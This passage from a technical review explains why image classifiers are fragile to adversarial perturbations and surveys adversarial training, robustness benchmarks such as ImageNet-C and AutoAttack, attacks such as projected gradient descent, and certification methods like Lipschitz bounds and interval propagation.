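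The gap between the data and the boundary helps to hide the problem. In a variant of the model with no gap, each class fills half a ball and the two halves touch along their flat faces. Random changes then expose the fragility at a rate that does not shrink to zero as the number of features grows. A small margin protects typical inputs from nearly all random changes but not from a deliberate one.

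To test whether real networks behave like this, the researchers trained a separate network for each pair of classes in three collections of small images and used two ready-made ImageNet classifiers. They attacked each image along the gradient and recorded the smallest change that altered its predicted class. Then they applied 2,000 random changes to the same image, each no larger than a fixed multiple of the successful attack. An image fails the random test if any of these changes alters its predicted class. The last two columns of the table give the share of attackable images that failed. Figures for the three small-image collections are medians over several pairs of classes.

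| Test images | Features | Accuracy | Attack succeeded | Random, up to 5 times as large | Random, up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not computed | 2.5% |
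| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.5% | 97.1% | not computed | 1.4% |

An earlier version of the paper, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), covers all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The attack's success rate on test images ranged from 69.8% for frogs against ships to 99.8% for cats against dogs. Random changes of the same size never altered the class of more than 0.26% of the attackable images.

The overall pattern matches the theory, and the networks with by far the most features are the hardest to fool with random changes. The numbers do not match a flat boundary, though. If each random change had a one in ten million chance of success, 2,000 changes per image would produce a success for about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but the observed figure was 40.6%. Either the boundaries bend towards the images in many places, or the attack missed shorter successful changes because it searched along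 only one direction. If the true distance to the boundary were half of what the attack found, the bound on the chance of success would rise to about 1% per random change, and 2,000 changes could easily include several successes.

### Whether linearity or dimension is the cause

In a linear model with many features, typical inputs lie close to the decision boundary only if the differences the model relies on are small, feature by feature, compared with the changes the attacker may make. In the linear example, the attack succeeded because the score was only 1.0 and the worst change was 3.0. But extra features can also give a model more evidence and therefore larger scores. If two classes differed by 0.1 in each of the 10,000 features, their typical scores would be 10 apart. An input in the middle of its class would then have a score of about 5, and changes of 0.03 per feature could not reverse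 its sign.

Researchers have also tested the linear explanation directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced these regions along lines through real inputs. An input and its one-step adversarial example lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed significantly more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the main assumption of the linear explanation, and *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019) also describes the explanation as refuted by later work.

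That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the network's scores can change almost linearly along a path that crosses many regions if the slope changes only slightly at each crossing. The result does rule out the strict claim that an input and its adversarial example share one linear region. But the one-step attack still succeeds, and it would fail if the gradient at the original image were not a useful guide to the scores a short distance away.

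Sutton and colleagues' geometrical account explains how an accurate classifier can have a boundary close to its inputs and why noise fails to push inputs across it, but their model assumes that the two classes are close together without explaining why. The number of features alone can't make a network fragile either, because some networks with equally many features are much more stable. The difference must come from the training or the data.

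### Predictive features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this fragility to the data. Images contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice and an attacker can easily reverse. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network uses these patterns along with features people recognize, such as ears and tails.

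"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, g is useful if the average of y · g(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes each image, within permitted limits, to make y · g(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

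To show that networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabeled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labeled images.
2. For each training image they picked a new class at random, and made a small adversarial change so that the network returned that class.
3. They replaced the label with the new class, so that a picture of a dog might now have the label "cat".
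4. They trained a fresh network on these images and labels only, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled images.

The adversarial changes must have contained information about the new class that also holds for real pictures of that class, because the fresh network did much better than guessing. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes and 95.3% after normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

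In a harder, more conclusive version of the experiment, the researchers chose the new label by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned only the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero on the ordinary test. The newly trained network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

They also ran the reverse experiment, starting with a network they had made more stable by training it on adversarial examples. They built new training images that kept the features this network used and made other features useless for predicting the class. An ordinary network trained normally on these images became fairly stable as well as accurate. When the researchers instead built the images from an ordinary network's features, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no stability. Because the number of pixels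 and the training method were the same in both cases, this is strong evidence against explanations based only on high dimension or network design.

The theory also explains why attacks carry over from one model to another, since networks trained on the same kind of data will pick up many of the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images relabeled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. Goodfellow and colleagues had also expected attacks to carry over, but the linear explanation does not account for how a network can learn to recognise real cats from pictures of altered dogs.

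On this account, fragility comes partly from a mismatch between two measures of distance. Suppose a faint pattern differs by 0.02 between two classes and varies by only 0.005 within each. The classes are four typical variations apart, so the pattern is excellent evidence of an image's class. But an attacker has to shift it by only a little over 0.01 to put an image on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes. In a simplified case with two bell-shaped clouds of data, the researchers proved that fragility comes exactly from this kind of mismatch. For a fixed total amount of variation, fragility is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

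The evidence does not show that every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and colleagues don't claim it does. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks and could not train a new network to classify well. They also cite Gabriel Goh, who found that a little visible information had leaked into the randomly relabeled set, but only enough to explain a small part of the accuracy of the network trained on it. The leak can't explain the result with the fixed rule, where using visible information would lower the network's accuracy. A further weakness is that researchers identify non-robust features mostly by attacking networks, and can rarely describe the patterns in the image.

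### Compression and superposition

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*. They argue that classifiers compress their input and decide on the basis of a small part of the evidence, so an attacker has to alter only that part. A longer treatment, *Trust but Verify* (2019), calls this the feature compression hypothesis and presents fragility as an unavoidable consequence of compression.

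A classifier that ignores many useful features can be fooled by a smaller change to its input. Suppose that two classes differ by 0.02 in each of 10,000 features. A classifier that weighs all the features equally has its boundary at a Euclidean distance of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 from the middle of each class. A classifier that uses only 100 of them has its boundary at √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, so an attack one-tenth the size succeeds, even though the other 9,900 features still match the original class.

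Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that a second check on the neglected evidence should expose the attack. Jacobsen and colleagues' reversible network fits the hypothesis because it used only some of its numbers to choose a class.

Every classifier reduces a whole image to one class, but some are far more fragile than others. The hypothesis has trouble explaining this difference unless it specifies which evidence a network discards. The argument also depends on how one measures distance. If the limit on the change applies to each feature separately, both classifiers in the example fail at just over 0.01.

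A more recent explanation attributes this fragility to how networks store what they have learned. A layer of a network is a list of numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Networks can represent more features than a layer has numbers by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap makes features interfere with one another. For example, if three features are stored in two numbers, with their directions 120 degrees apart, strengthening one feature by 0.2 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.1.

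An attacker can exploit many slight overlaps at once. If a feature overlaps by 0.03 with each of 1,000 others, and the attacker shifts each of those features by 0.05 in the most harmful direction, the first feature's reading moves by 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 1.5. Random shifts of the same size would typically move it by about 0.05. The sum has the same form as in the linear example, but its terms come from features inside the network instead of pixels.

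*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from its experiments that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and suggests, more speculatively, that it could account for all the known phenomena. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) pursues the same idea with gradient attacks on small artificial models and public datasets. Unlike the other explanations, superposition implies that an attack on one feature should work through the particular features that overlap with it, and that a network with more room per feature should be less fragile, even when the training data are the same.

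The relabeling experiment is hard to explain by superposition alone. If overlaps between features were accidents of how one network stores them, the changes that exploit them would teach a new network nothing about real images. They would resemble Nakkiran's examples more than those of Ilyas and colleagues. Defenders of superposition could reply that networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways, but much of the explanation would then again lie in the structure of the data. Superposition and reliance on faint patterns in the data may well operate together, since a network that uses thousands of these patterns needs somewhere to store them.

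### Training against the worst case

Whatever the cause, the most direct remedy is to train a network on the changes that fool it. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the worst loss that any permitted change can produce:

minimise the average, over training examples (x, y), of the largest loss at (x + r, y) for any r in the perturbation set.

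In practice, a computer repeats four steps:

1. It takes a small batch of training examples.
2. With the weights fixed, it searches for the change to each example that raises the loss most.
3. It computes the loss on the changed examples, keeping their original labels.
4. It adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss, then returns to step 1.

The search for adversarial examples has to be repeated each time the weights change, because earlier examples may no longer work against the updated network. The training therefore takes a lot of computation. It also makes the network resistant only to the changes that the search finds, so stronger attacks can still succeed if the search is weak.

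For a linear model with two classes, finding the worst change to the input requires no search. This change lowers the score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example with 10,000 features, that sum is 100, so with ε = 0.03 adversarial training would treat a score of 1.0 as −2.0. The model can reduce its loss by finding larger differences between the classes or by using smaller weights on features that add little.

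This resembles the common technique of penalising large weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the adversarial penalty fades once the model classifies an example confidently enough, whereas the weight penalty never does. When they applied a weight penalty to the first layer of their digit network, even a very small one left the network with an error rate above 5% on its training data.

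They trained a deep network on an equal mixture of ordinary digits and one-step adversarial examples, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As expected from the earlier arithmetic, training with random noise of the same maximum size did almost nothing, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Sutton and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where training with even large random noise hardly reduced the success of attacks and considerably lowered accuracy.

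The improvement was partial. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. It also misclassified 19.6% of the examples computed for the original network, a slightly higher rate than for examples computed for itself.

### Whether stability has to cost accuracy

Many researchers expect adversarial training to make a network less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a simple argument suggests that this is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a model classifies moles as malignant or benign using one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and indicates the right class 90% of the time. Each weak feature averages +0.03 for malignant moles and −0.03 for benign ones, with an independent random error of typical size 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages +300 or −300 with a typical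 error of 100, so its sign indicates the right class 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can make the weak features of a malignant mole look exactly like those of a benign one. Under this attack, a model that relies on the sum of the weak features is right about 0.1% of the time. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack. No model can do much better than 90% on ordinary moles and also withstand the attack, because it would have to follow the weak features when they conflict with the strong one, and the attacker can create that conflict at will.

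Ilyas and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their bell-shaped clouds of data, and note that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had reached a similar one earlier. But the conclusion depends on the data and on the attacker's limit. If the attacker in the mole example can shift each feature by only 0.01, the sum of the weak features still gives the right answer about 98% of the time under attack, so a model loses little by using it. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly stable. Ordinary training finds an equally accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the stable one without losing accuracy.

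Adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered handwritten digits in one experiment and reduced it in another. In Goodfellow and colleagues' work, it lowered the error rate from 0.94% to 0.84% in one network and from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% in a larger version. The extra examples seem to have prevented overfitting. In the experiment by Rauter and colleagues, accuracy fell by almost four points. The two groups used different networks and test images, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Goodfellow and colleagues' network still failed on more than a sixth of the one-step adversarial examples, so their result shows only that some stability can be gained without losing ordinary accuracy.

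*Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* cites a study of leading image classifiers in which the more accurate ones were more sensitive to attack. This would be expected if accuracy on ordinary images came partly from non-robust features, but comparisons between ordinary networks give only indirect evidence. These networks also differed in design, and nobody had trained them for stability.

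The same paper also cites evidence that increasing a network's capacity can by itself make it more resistant. Goodfellow and colleagues had to enlarge their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer to get their best result. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests this may be because overlapping features let a network represent more than it otherwise could, so a network that has to avoid harmful overlaps needs more room to represent the same things. A larger network might therefore recover some of the accuracy lost in an experiment. The loss in the mole example would remain at any size, because there the attacker can erase the evidence itself.

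## Testing stability with noise, corruptions and attacks

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, like those in CIFAR-10, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number may rise or fall by up to 8 of its 256 brightness levels, the image has about 17^3,072 permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Testers cannot run a model on all of them, so they draw changes at random, imitate the damage caused by cameras and weather, or search for the most harmful change. A model that looks stable under one of these methods can fail badly under another.

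### Random changes

In a random test, the tester chooses an input, draws changes to it from an assumed distribution (3,000, for example), and counts how many alter the output.

Suppose the output stays the same in all 3,000 trials. The true share need not be zero, but it is unlikely to be large. If it were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 trials in a row without a change would be

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05,

and for any larger share it would be smaller still. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of such changes alter the output. After n trials without a change, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 3/n. If 30 of the 3,000 trials had altered the output, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 1.4%.

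Passing random trials doesn't show how a model responds to the worst change. The linear model with 10,000 features described earlier would pass 3,000 random trials, or even three trillion, but an attacker with the same limit per feature can reverse its output at once.

The 0.1% limit also applies only to the input that the tester chose. If each trial uses a different photograph, the limit applies to the average across photographs. Photographs whose predictions flip under half of the changes would add only 0.05 percentage points to that average if they made up one in a thousand.

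The usual bounds assume that the tester chose the number of trials in advance, so a tester who watches the results come in and stops as soon as they look good will be overconfident. Some of the methods that Zhao surveys avoid this with an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality and explicit rules for stopping early.

### Failures too rare for plain sampling

For a single input, a tester needs three million trials without a failure to show that fewer than one change in a million alters the output. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million to within about 10% requires roughly a hundred failures, which takes 100 million trials. At 1,000 images per second, that is 28 hours of computing for one image.

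Zhao lists several estimators for this situation. The first, from 2019, uses multi-level splitting, which approaches the rare event in stages. It needs the model's scores but not its internal workings. In outline:

1. Draw 1,000 random changes and record the margin after each one, meaning the gap between the score of the original class and the best score of any other class.
2. Keep the 100 changes with the smallest margins, and make the largest of those margins the new threshold.
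3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Shift each copy at random many times, in a way that respects the assumed distribution, and reject any shift that lifts the margin back above the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the kept changes have margins below zero, which means that the output has changed.

Each round keeps a tenth of the changes. If the sixth round reaches the boundary, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. This takes a few thousand starting points and the shifts between rounds. The method works well if the margin shrinks steadily on the way to a failure. If the failures lie in a small region that the margin does not help locate, the copies drift elsewhere and the estimate is too low.

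Zhao found 15 papers on such estimates, nearly all about image classifiers, and no shared benchmark on which to compare them.

### Fog, blur and compression

Adding independent noise to every pixel does not closely imitate real problems such as a dirty lens. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tests more realistic changes, using programs that damage the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, weather such as snow, frost and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Models tested on the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, should not have been trained on these corruptions, because a model can learn to cope with one kind of blur and still fail on another.

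Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that Szegedy and colleagues had also attacked:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities).

The mean corruption error is the average of the corruption errors over the 15 corruptions, and is 100% for AlexNet by definition. The relative corruption error subtracts each model's error rate on undamaged photographs before dividing by AlexNet's result. Suppose a model errs on 24% of undamaged photographs and on an average of 60% in fog, while AlexNet errs on 44% and 80%. The model's corruption error for fog is 60/80, or 75%. Its relative corruption error is 36/36, or 100%, because fog raises both models' error rates by 36 percentage points.

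The first results were similar to this example. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, had a mean corruption error of 76.7% but a relative mean corruption error of 105%. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs because it had a lower error rate to begin with, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Larger networks did better. ResNeXt-101 had a mean corruption error of 62.2% and a relative one of 80.1%.

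ImageNet-C counts wrong predictions, so its scores mix stability with accuracy. The companion test, ImageNet-P, is closer to the definition of stability because it compares a model's predictions with one another. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which the picture gradually changes, for example by sliding sideways one pixel at a time, tilting or brightening. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs for which the model predicts different classes. Noise does not build up from frame to frame, so for noise the test compares each frame with the original photograph instead. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate.

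When the size of the picture changed gradually, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or four or five times in a 30-step video. No attacker had chosen these frames. The mean flip rate over the ten kinds of video was 58.0% for ResNet-50 and 43.2% for ResNeXt-101.

### Corruption scores in 2025 and 2026

Those networks are now outdated, but *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an image network with 7 billion parameters, reports scores for recent models. For each model, the researchers kept the trained network fixed and fitted only a linear classifier on top. The table compares some of these scores with those from 2019.

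| Network | Error on undamaged photographs | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9% | 30.0% |
| Perception Encoder | 10.7% | 22.7% |
| DINOv3 | 11.6% | 19.6% |

ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on undamaged photographs but 77% as many on damaged ones. DINOv3 made 27% as many on undamaged photographs and about 20% as many on damaged ones, so its advantage over AlexNet is larger on damaged photographs. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder are almost equally accurate on undamaged photographs but differ by more than seven points on damaged ones, so ordinary accuracy no longer predicts the corruption score well.

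The comparison across years is loose because the newer networks received larger images, and many were trained on enormous collections that must contain plenty of blurred and compressed pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test models on corruptions they had not seen in training, but these networks may have seen some of the 15.

Smaller models still have low accuracy on newer suites with other corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small networks at the highest severity, using a technique that saves computation by having the networks process fewer image pieces. Average accuracy was around 50% on one suite and 42% on another. With simulated bit errors, which scramble parts of the image file, it was about 16%.

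Part of that loss may be unavoidable. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. At that level the change is no longer small, and a model may be right to change its answer.

A good ImageNet-C score is evidence of low average error across the benchmark's 15 kinds of damage, with each kind and severity weighted equally. A model with a good score may still do badly under a particular clinic's lamp or in the worst fog.

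### Projected gradient descent

A test of the worst case needs a search. The one-step gradient attack makes a single large move, and it misses many adversarial examples because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many small moves and recomputes the gradient after each. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the basic update as

new x′ = clip(x′ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x′)),

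where α is the step size. With a limit of ε per pixel, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start at the original image x, or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip the result. Any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1.
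5. Return to step 2, and stop when the model errs or the steps run out.

Step 4 is the projection that gives the method its name. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, uses typical settings: a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), a step of 2/255 and 100 steps. A pixel that starts at 0.98 can then take values between about 0.949 and 1. It takes four steps to move a pixel from its original value to the limit, and the other 96 let it move back when the gradient changes sign.

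A tester can also repeat the attack with different limits on the size of the change to find the smallest limit at which the attack works. The size of the change found there is an upper bound on the stability radius, because the model fails at that size and may also fail at a smaller one.

A successful attack proves that the model is not stable at that input, because the altered image is in the perturbation set and the output is different. Anyone can check this by running the model once. A failed attack shows only that the output did not change for the hundred or so images along one path. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey.

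Stronger attacks often find adversarial examples that weaker ones miss. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) give results for an adversarially trained ResNet-101 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with perturbations limited to 4/255. The network classified 710 photographs correctly before any attack, 465 after 100 steps of projected gradient descent, and 422 after a stronger set of attacks. At least 43 photographs that withstood projected gradient descent therefore had an adversarial example within the limit. For Swin-L, a more stable network, the gap between the two attacks was 16 photographs.

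### Defences that hide the gradient

An attack can also fail because the gradient is useless, even though adversarial examples are no further away. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a classifier's scores by 10,000. This does not change which class has the highest score, so every prediction and every stability radius stays the same. But the class probabilities become so extreme that, for almost every correctly classified image, the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1 and the loss to exactly 0. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, so projected gradient descent stays at its starting point. The model would score far better in the test without being any more stable.

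Some published defences had the same effect as that trick, but less obviously. One rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network receives it. Between two levels, a slight change to the pixel has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Another adds a random step, such as resizing the image by a random amount, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.

An attacker can get around all of these defences. Dividing the scores by 10,000 restores the gradient. For the rounding step, the attacker computes the gradient as if the pixels had not been rounded, which is accurate enough to be useful. For a random step, the attacker averages the gradients from many runs. The attacker can also compute the attack on a similar undefended network and use it on the defended one, or search by trial and error without any gradient.

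In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Researchers then began to test defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more published defences, even though many of the teams behind them had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Most of those teams had presumably tested in good faith, but people who have built a defence have little reason to keep looking for weaknesses once their own attack has failed.

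An attack that uses gradients has more information than one that doesn't, so it should do at least as well. If it does clearly worse, something is wrong with the gradients. *Auto-ART* compares the two kinds of attack and runs other checks for hidden gradients before the main test. Another good check is to raise the limit to 1 per pixel, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture. If the model still seems accurate, the attack is broken.

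### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Results are hard to compare when every team chooses its own attack. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. One of these loss functions does not depend on the overall scale of the model's scores, so multiplying them by 10,000 would not stop the attack. The third attack looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary. The fourth changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, without using a gradient. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

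RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks published models by this measure. Some earlier claims of robustness did not hold up under the fixed test. In a late 2020 version of the CIFAR-10 list, four published defences with ordinary accuracies of 89% to 94% had robust accuracies of 1.35% or less under changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. One of them scored 0.00%, the same as a network with no defence.

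Developers can build a model that passes a fixed test but fails a different one. RobustBench describes adaptive attacks as valuable but too slow and too varied to standardise. Instead, it restricts the kinds of model it admits, to exclude those that merely obstruct gradients, and invites others to submit stronger attacks. The leading model in late 2020 had a robust accuracy of 65.87% under its developers' own attack and 65.88% under AutoAttack, a difference of one image in a test set of 10,000. This suggests that AutoAttack comes close to the best known attacks on networks made stable by adversarial training, though it doesn't prove that no better attack exists.

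### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the RobustBench results with the accuracy of models trained without regard to attacks. The table shows the most robust model in each of the four lists as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 consists of small images in 100 classes.

| Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best accuracy of any ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
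| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean size 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Under the per-pixel limits for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an attacker can turn about one in five of the leading model's correct answers into wrong ones. The leading models are also less accurate than ordinarily trained models before any attack. Some of that difference comes from network design rather than training for stability, so Bunzel also compared models of the same design. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than their ordinarily trained counterparts. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, the average gap was 7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact match in design.

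Scores on these tests have risen slowly. The model that introduced modern adversarial training in 2018 scored 44.0% on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, and the leader in late 2020 scored 65.9%. The current leader dates from 2024, and none of the lists includes a model from a later year. Further progress may have become harder, or researchers may just have moved to other problems.

Robust accuracy also falls steeply as the limit rises. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 results for one small network design. With ten-step adversarial training, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.0% at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. A training method that needs less compute scored seven points lower at 8/255 and zero at 16/255.

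### Whether the scores predict behaviour in use

People often hope that a model with high robust accuracy has learned to see more as people do and will therefore cope with untested changes. Reznik and colleagues looked for images on which robust models disagree. They used a search program to adjust an image generator's input until two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently returned different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such images, with ten people judging each image.

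The four classifiers behind the images matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The average over the four classifiers has to be close to 50% whatever people answer, because the two models compared on each image always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any given person. The narrow range of match rates does show that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others.

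The better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images are artificial, and the search selected them because robust models disagree on them, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. But the gap shows that a model's output can be stable under small changes to ordinary photographs even though the model places the boundary between two classes differently from people.

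Results on one test of stability also carry over poorly to another. Other researchers broke adversarial logit pairing, a defence against attacks, soon after its publication. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a network trained with it changed its prediction between frames 41% less often on a small-image version of ImageNet-P. A tester who looked only at attacks would have discarded a method that helps with ordinary camera movement. Testing only for stability between frames is more dangerous, because a model that passes may have no resistance to an attacker.

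None of these benchmarks weights its images by how often a deployed model will receive similar ones. Software engineers call such a weighting an operational profile, and Zhao describes work that estimates one from data by dividing the possible inputs into regions. A clinic whose lens fogs up in one photograph out of fifty needs that frequency and a set of its own fogged photographs, neither of which the ImageNet-C average provides.

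## Proving that an output is stable

A certificate proves that no change in the perturbation set alters the model's output at a given input, whereas a failed attack shows only that the changes it tried did not. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an input without a certificate may still be stable.

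*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how stable a model is from how easily its stability can be proved. A network may resist every attack even though there is no way to prove that it always will. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance to its boundary has a simple formula, but that distance may be so small that a slight change in the input alters the output.

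### Slope bounds

The cheapest proofs divide the margin by a limit on how fast it can shrink, as in the earlier example with a radius of 0.5. The limit usually comes from the class scores. Suppose the list of scores, treated as a point in space, moves by at most L for each unit of Euclidean distance that the input moves. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If the top score leads the next one by M, the predicted class cannot change within

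radius = M ÷ (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because the lead shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the second-highest score rises by the same amount. If the list of scores moves a distance d in that direction, each of the two scores changes by d/√2, so the lead shrinks by √2d, or about 1.41d. With M = 2 and L = 10, the radius is 2 ÷ 14.1, or about 0.14. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also states the result for other ways of measuring distance.

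M comes from a single run of the model, but L is harder to find. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), computing the smallest valid L for a network is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Developers can instead multiply the constants of the individual layers, but the product may be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies its first number by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. Together, however, the layers return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and a certificate based on the product would be a hundred times too small.

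Many developers now avoid this problem by building networks from layers whose constant is at most 1. They use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing any distances, and simple non-linear steps that never increase a distance. The product of the constants then never exceeds 1, however many layers they stack. They still have to train the network to produce large leads, because a small lead M gives a small radius even when L is exact.

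### Carrying ranges through a network

Interval propagation works out the range of values that each unit in a network can take. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, and two ReLU units. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes

score = ReLU(2a − b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1.5) − 1

and returns "yes" if the score is positive. At a = 1 and b = 0.5 the score is 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5, so the output is "yes". If each input may change by up to 0.1, then a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The ranges follow step by step:

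1. 2a − b lies between 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both ends are positive, so the first ReLU leaves the range as it is.
2. a + b − 1.5 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second ReLU returns something between 0 and 0.2.
3. The score therefore lies between 1.2 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.2 and 1.8 − 0 − 1 = 0.8.

The range includes negative numbers, so this calculation doesn't prove that the output stays "yes". But the output is stable, because the lowest score any permitted change can produce is 0.2.

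The calculation loses precision because it treats quantities as independent when they come from the same inputs. A smaller example isolates the fault. Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between 0.9 and 1.1.

The two ReLU outputs are always equal, so their difference, y, is always 0. Interval propagation gives each ReLU a range from 0.9 to 1.1 and subtracts one range from the other, which yields bounds of −0.2 and 0.2 for y. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless, unless the developers have trained the network to keep them narrow.

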